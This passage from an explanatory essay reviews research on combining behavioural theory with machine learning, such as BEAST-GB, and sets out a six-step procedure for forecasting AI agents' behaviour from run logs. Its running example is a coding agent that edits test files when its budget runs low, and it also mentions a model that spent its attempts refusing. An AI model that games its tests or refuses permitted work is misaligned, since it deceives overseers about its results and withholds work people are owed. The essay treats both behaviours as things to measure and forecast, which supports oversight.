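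The April 2024 draft of the paper gives detailed results for the competition and two larger datasets. It scores forecasts by "completeness", where random guessing gets 0% and a perfect model gets 100%. A perfect model's only errors come from the limited number of participants.

| Data | BEAST alone | BEAST-GB |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Choices13k, nearly 10,000 tasks | 65.8% | 96.2% |
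| HAB22, tasks from 15 experiments | 36% | 94.8% |

In the competition, BEAST-GB's score fell to 82.8% when the researchers removed BEAST's forecast and retrained the model. The theory was most useful when data were scarce. On Choices13k, BEAST-GB trained on 176 tasks was slightly more accurate than a purely data-driven neural network trained on about 9,000. When BEAST-GB was trained on all the data, removing BEAST's forecast made no significant difference, because the model could reconstruct the forecast from the other features. Removing all the features based on the theory still increased the squared error by about 9%.

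The HAB22 result resembles the reader's. BEAST's forecasts were far off, but they ranked the tasks well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the predicted and observed orders. The fitted model, BEAST-GB, could use the ranking and correct the numbers. BEAST accounts for only part of BEAST-GB's accuracy, though. BEAST-GB's score fell only slightly without BEAST's forecast, and a version of prospect theory reached 93.8% on the same data with no machine learning.

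Some tasks in HAB22 appeared in more than one experiment, so a forecaster could predict people's choices in one experiment from the base rate observed for the identical task in the others. BEAST-GB, trained on the other 14 experiments, had 10% less squared error than these base-rate predictions. Each base rate comes from a limited number of people, whereas the model learns from all the tasks.

With enough data, models with little or no theory can also predict behaviour very well. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025), a neural network trained on more than 90,000 choices in simple games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) reports a similar result for Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, including in some entirely new domains. Both papers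 compare a trained model with theories used alone, so they don't show whether adding the theories as features would have improved the trained models.

Researchers have found other ways to put a theory into a model. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) trains a neural network to imitate a theory and then adjusts the network to human data, stopping when its forecasts of held-out data no longer improve. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) includes an approach closer to reading logs, in which a language model extracts features based on BEAST from a description of each lottery and a regression weights them.

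Engineers could do the same with transcripts, but the size of the log limits how many features they can use. BEAST's forecast summarises the whole theory in a single number, and it was the most useful feature in the competition. The equivalent for the coding agent is the reader's stated probability. With a few hundred runs, the engineers might fit a model that uses this probability and the program's size as inputs. They would need many more runs to weight a dozen of the reader's observations separately.

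### A procedure for forecasting from logs

The engineers could combine these methods in six steps. Some steps are based on direct evidence from AI systems, while others are inferred from studies of clinicians, students or sales planners. Evidence for the separate steps doesn't show that the whole procedure beats a good base rate.

1. Write the question so that a script or a stranger could settle it, for example "Will the agent change or delete a file in the test folder during this run?" Specify which runs count and when the forecast is due. This is a requirement for scoring forecasts, and it follows Grove and Meehl's rules for comparing clinicians with formulas.

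2. Record the base rate before reading any transcripts, with a correction for a small sample. There is direct evidence that simple rates are useful, since assuming no change from the previous model did about as well on average as OpenAI's simulation. The advice to write the rate down first is an inference from people's overconfidence when they predict that a peer will behave unusually. If the engineers intend to average the forecasts, one person should calculate the rate and another should read without seeing it.

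3. Read a random sample of earlier runs, including uneventful ones, and cut off any run whose outcome is still to be forecast. Direct evidence shows that reading logs uncovers behaviour that pass rates hide, such as the model that spent its attempts refusing. It doesn't show that the reader's forecasts improve. Forecasting at several points during the reading, as in Oskamp's experiment, would show whether they do.

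4. State the reason for any adjustment and what else it predicts. An engineer might write, "The agent edits tests when its budget is nearly gone, so it should edit fewer when the budget is larger." They should also check that the base rate doesn't already include the reason. If every run in the reference class had a small budget, raising the forecast for a small budget counts it twice. This step is an inference from business forecasting. Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software with space for notes, but planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain their past adjustments from them. Fildes and colleagues recommend choosing reasons from a standard list, which would let planners learn from similar cases, but they didn't test this.

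5. Test the reason with an altered prompt where possible. The engineers could state a larger budget in the prompt and run 30 different tasks. If the true rate were still 10%, they would see no edits at all only about 4% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues provide direct evidence that altered prompts can identify what causes a language model's behaviour. Whether knowing the cause then improves forecasts of ordinary runs is a further question.

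6. Score the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts separately, and separate the upward adjustments from the downward ones. The sales data show directly how much an overall average can conceal, but for AI agents this is an inference. Reasons that keep coming up can become features in a fitted model. That has direct support from AI systems, because language models' demand ratings and hidden states both improved forecasts when a fitted model weighted them.

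Scores may not be enough to change what forecasters do. Goodwin (2000) notes that people make unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts and ignore good ones that they should have used as a starting point. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. The engineers could therefore agree on a rule before they start, such as dropping any reason for adjustment if the forecasts adjusted for that reason were less accurate than the base rate over its last 50 uses.
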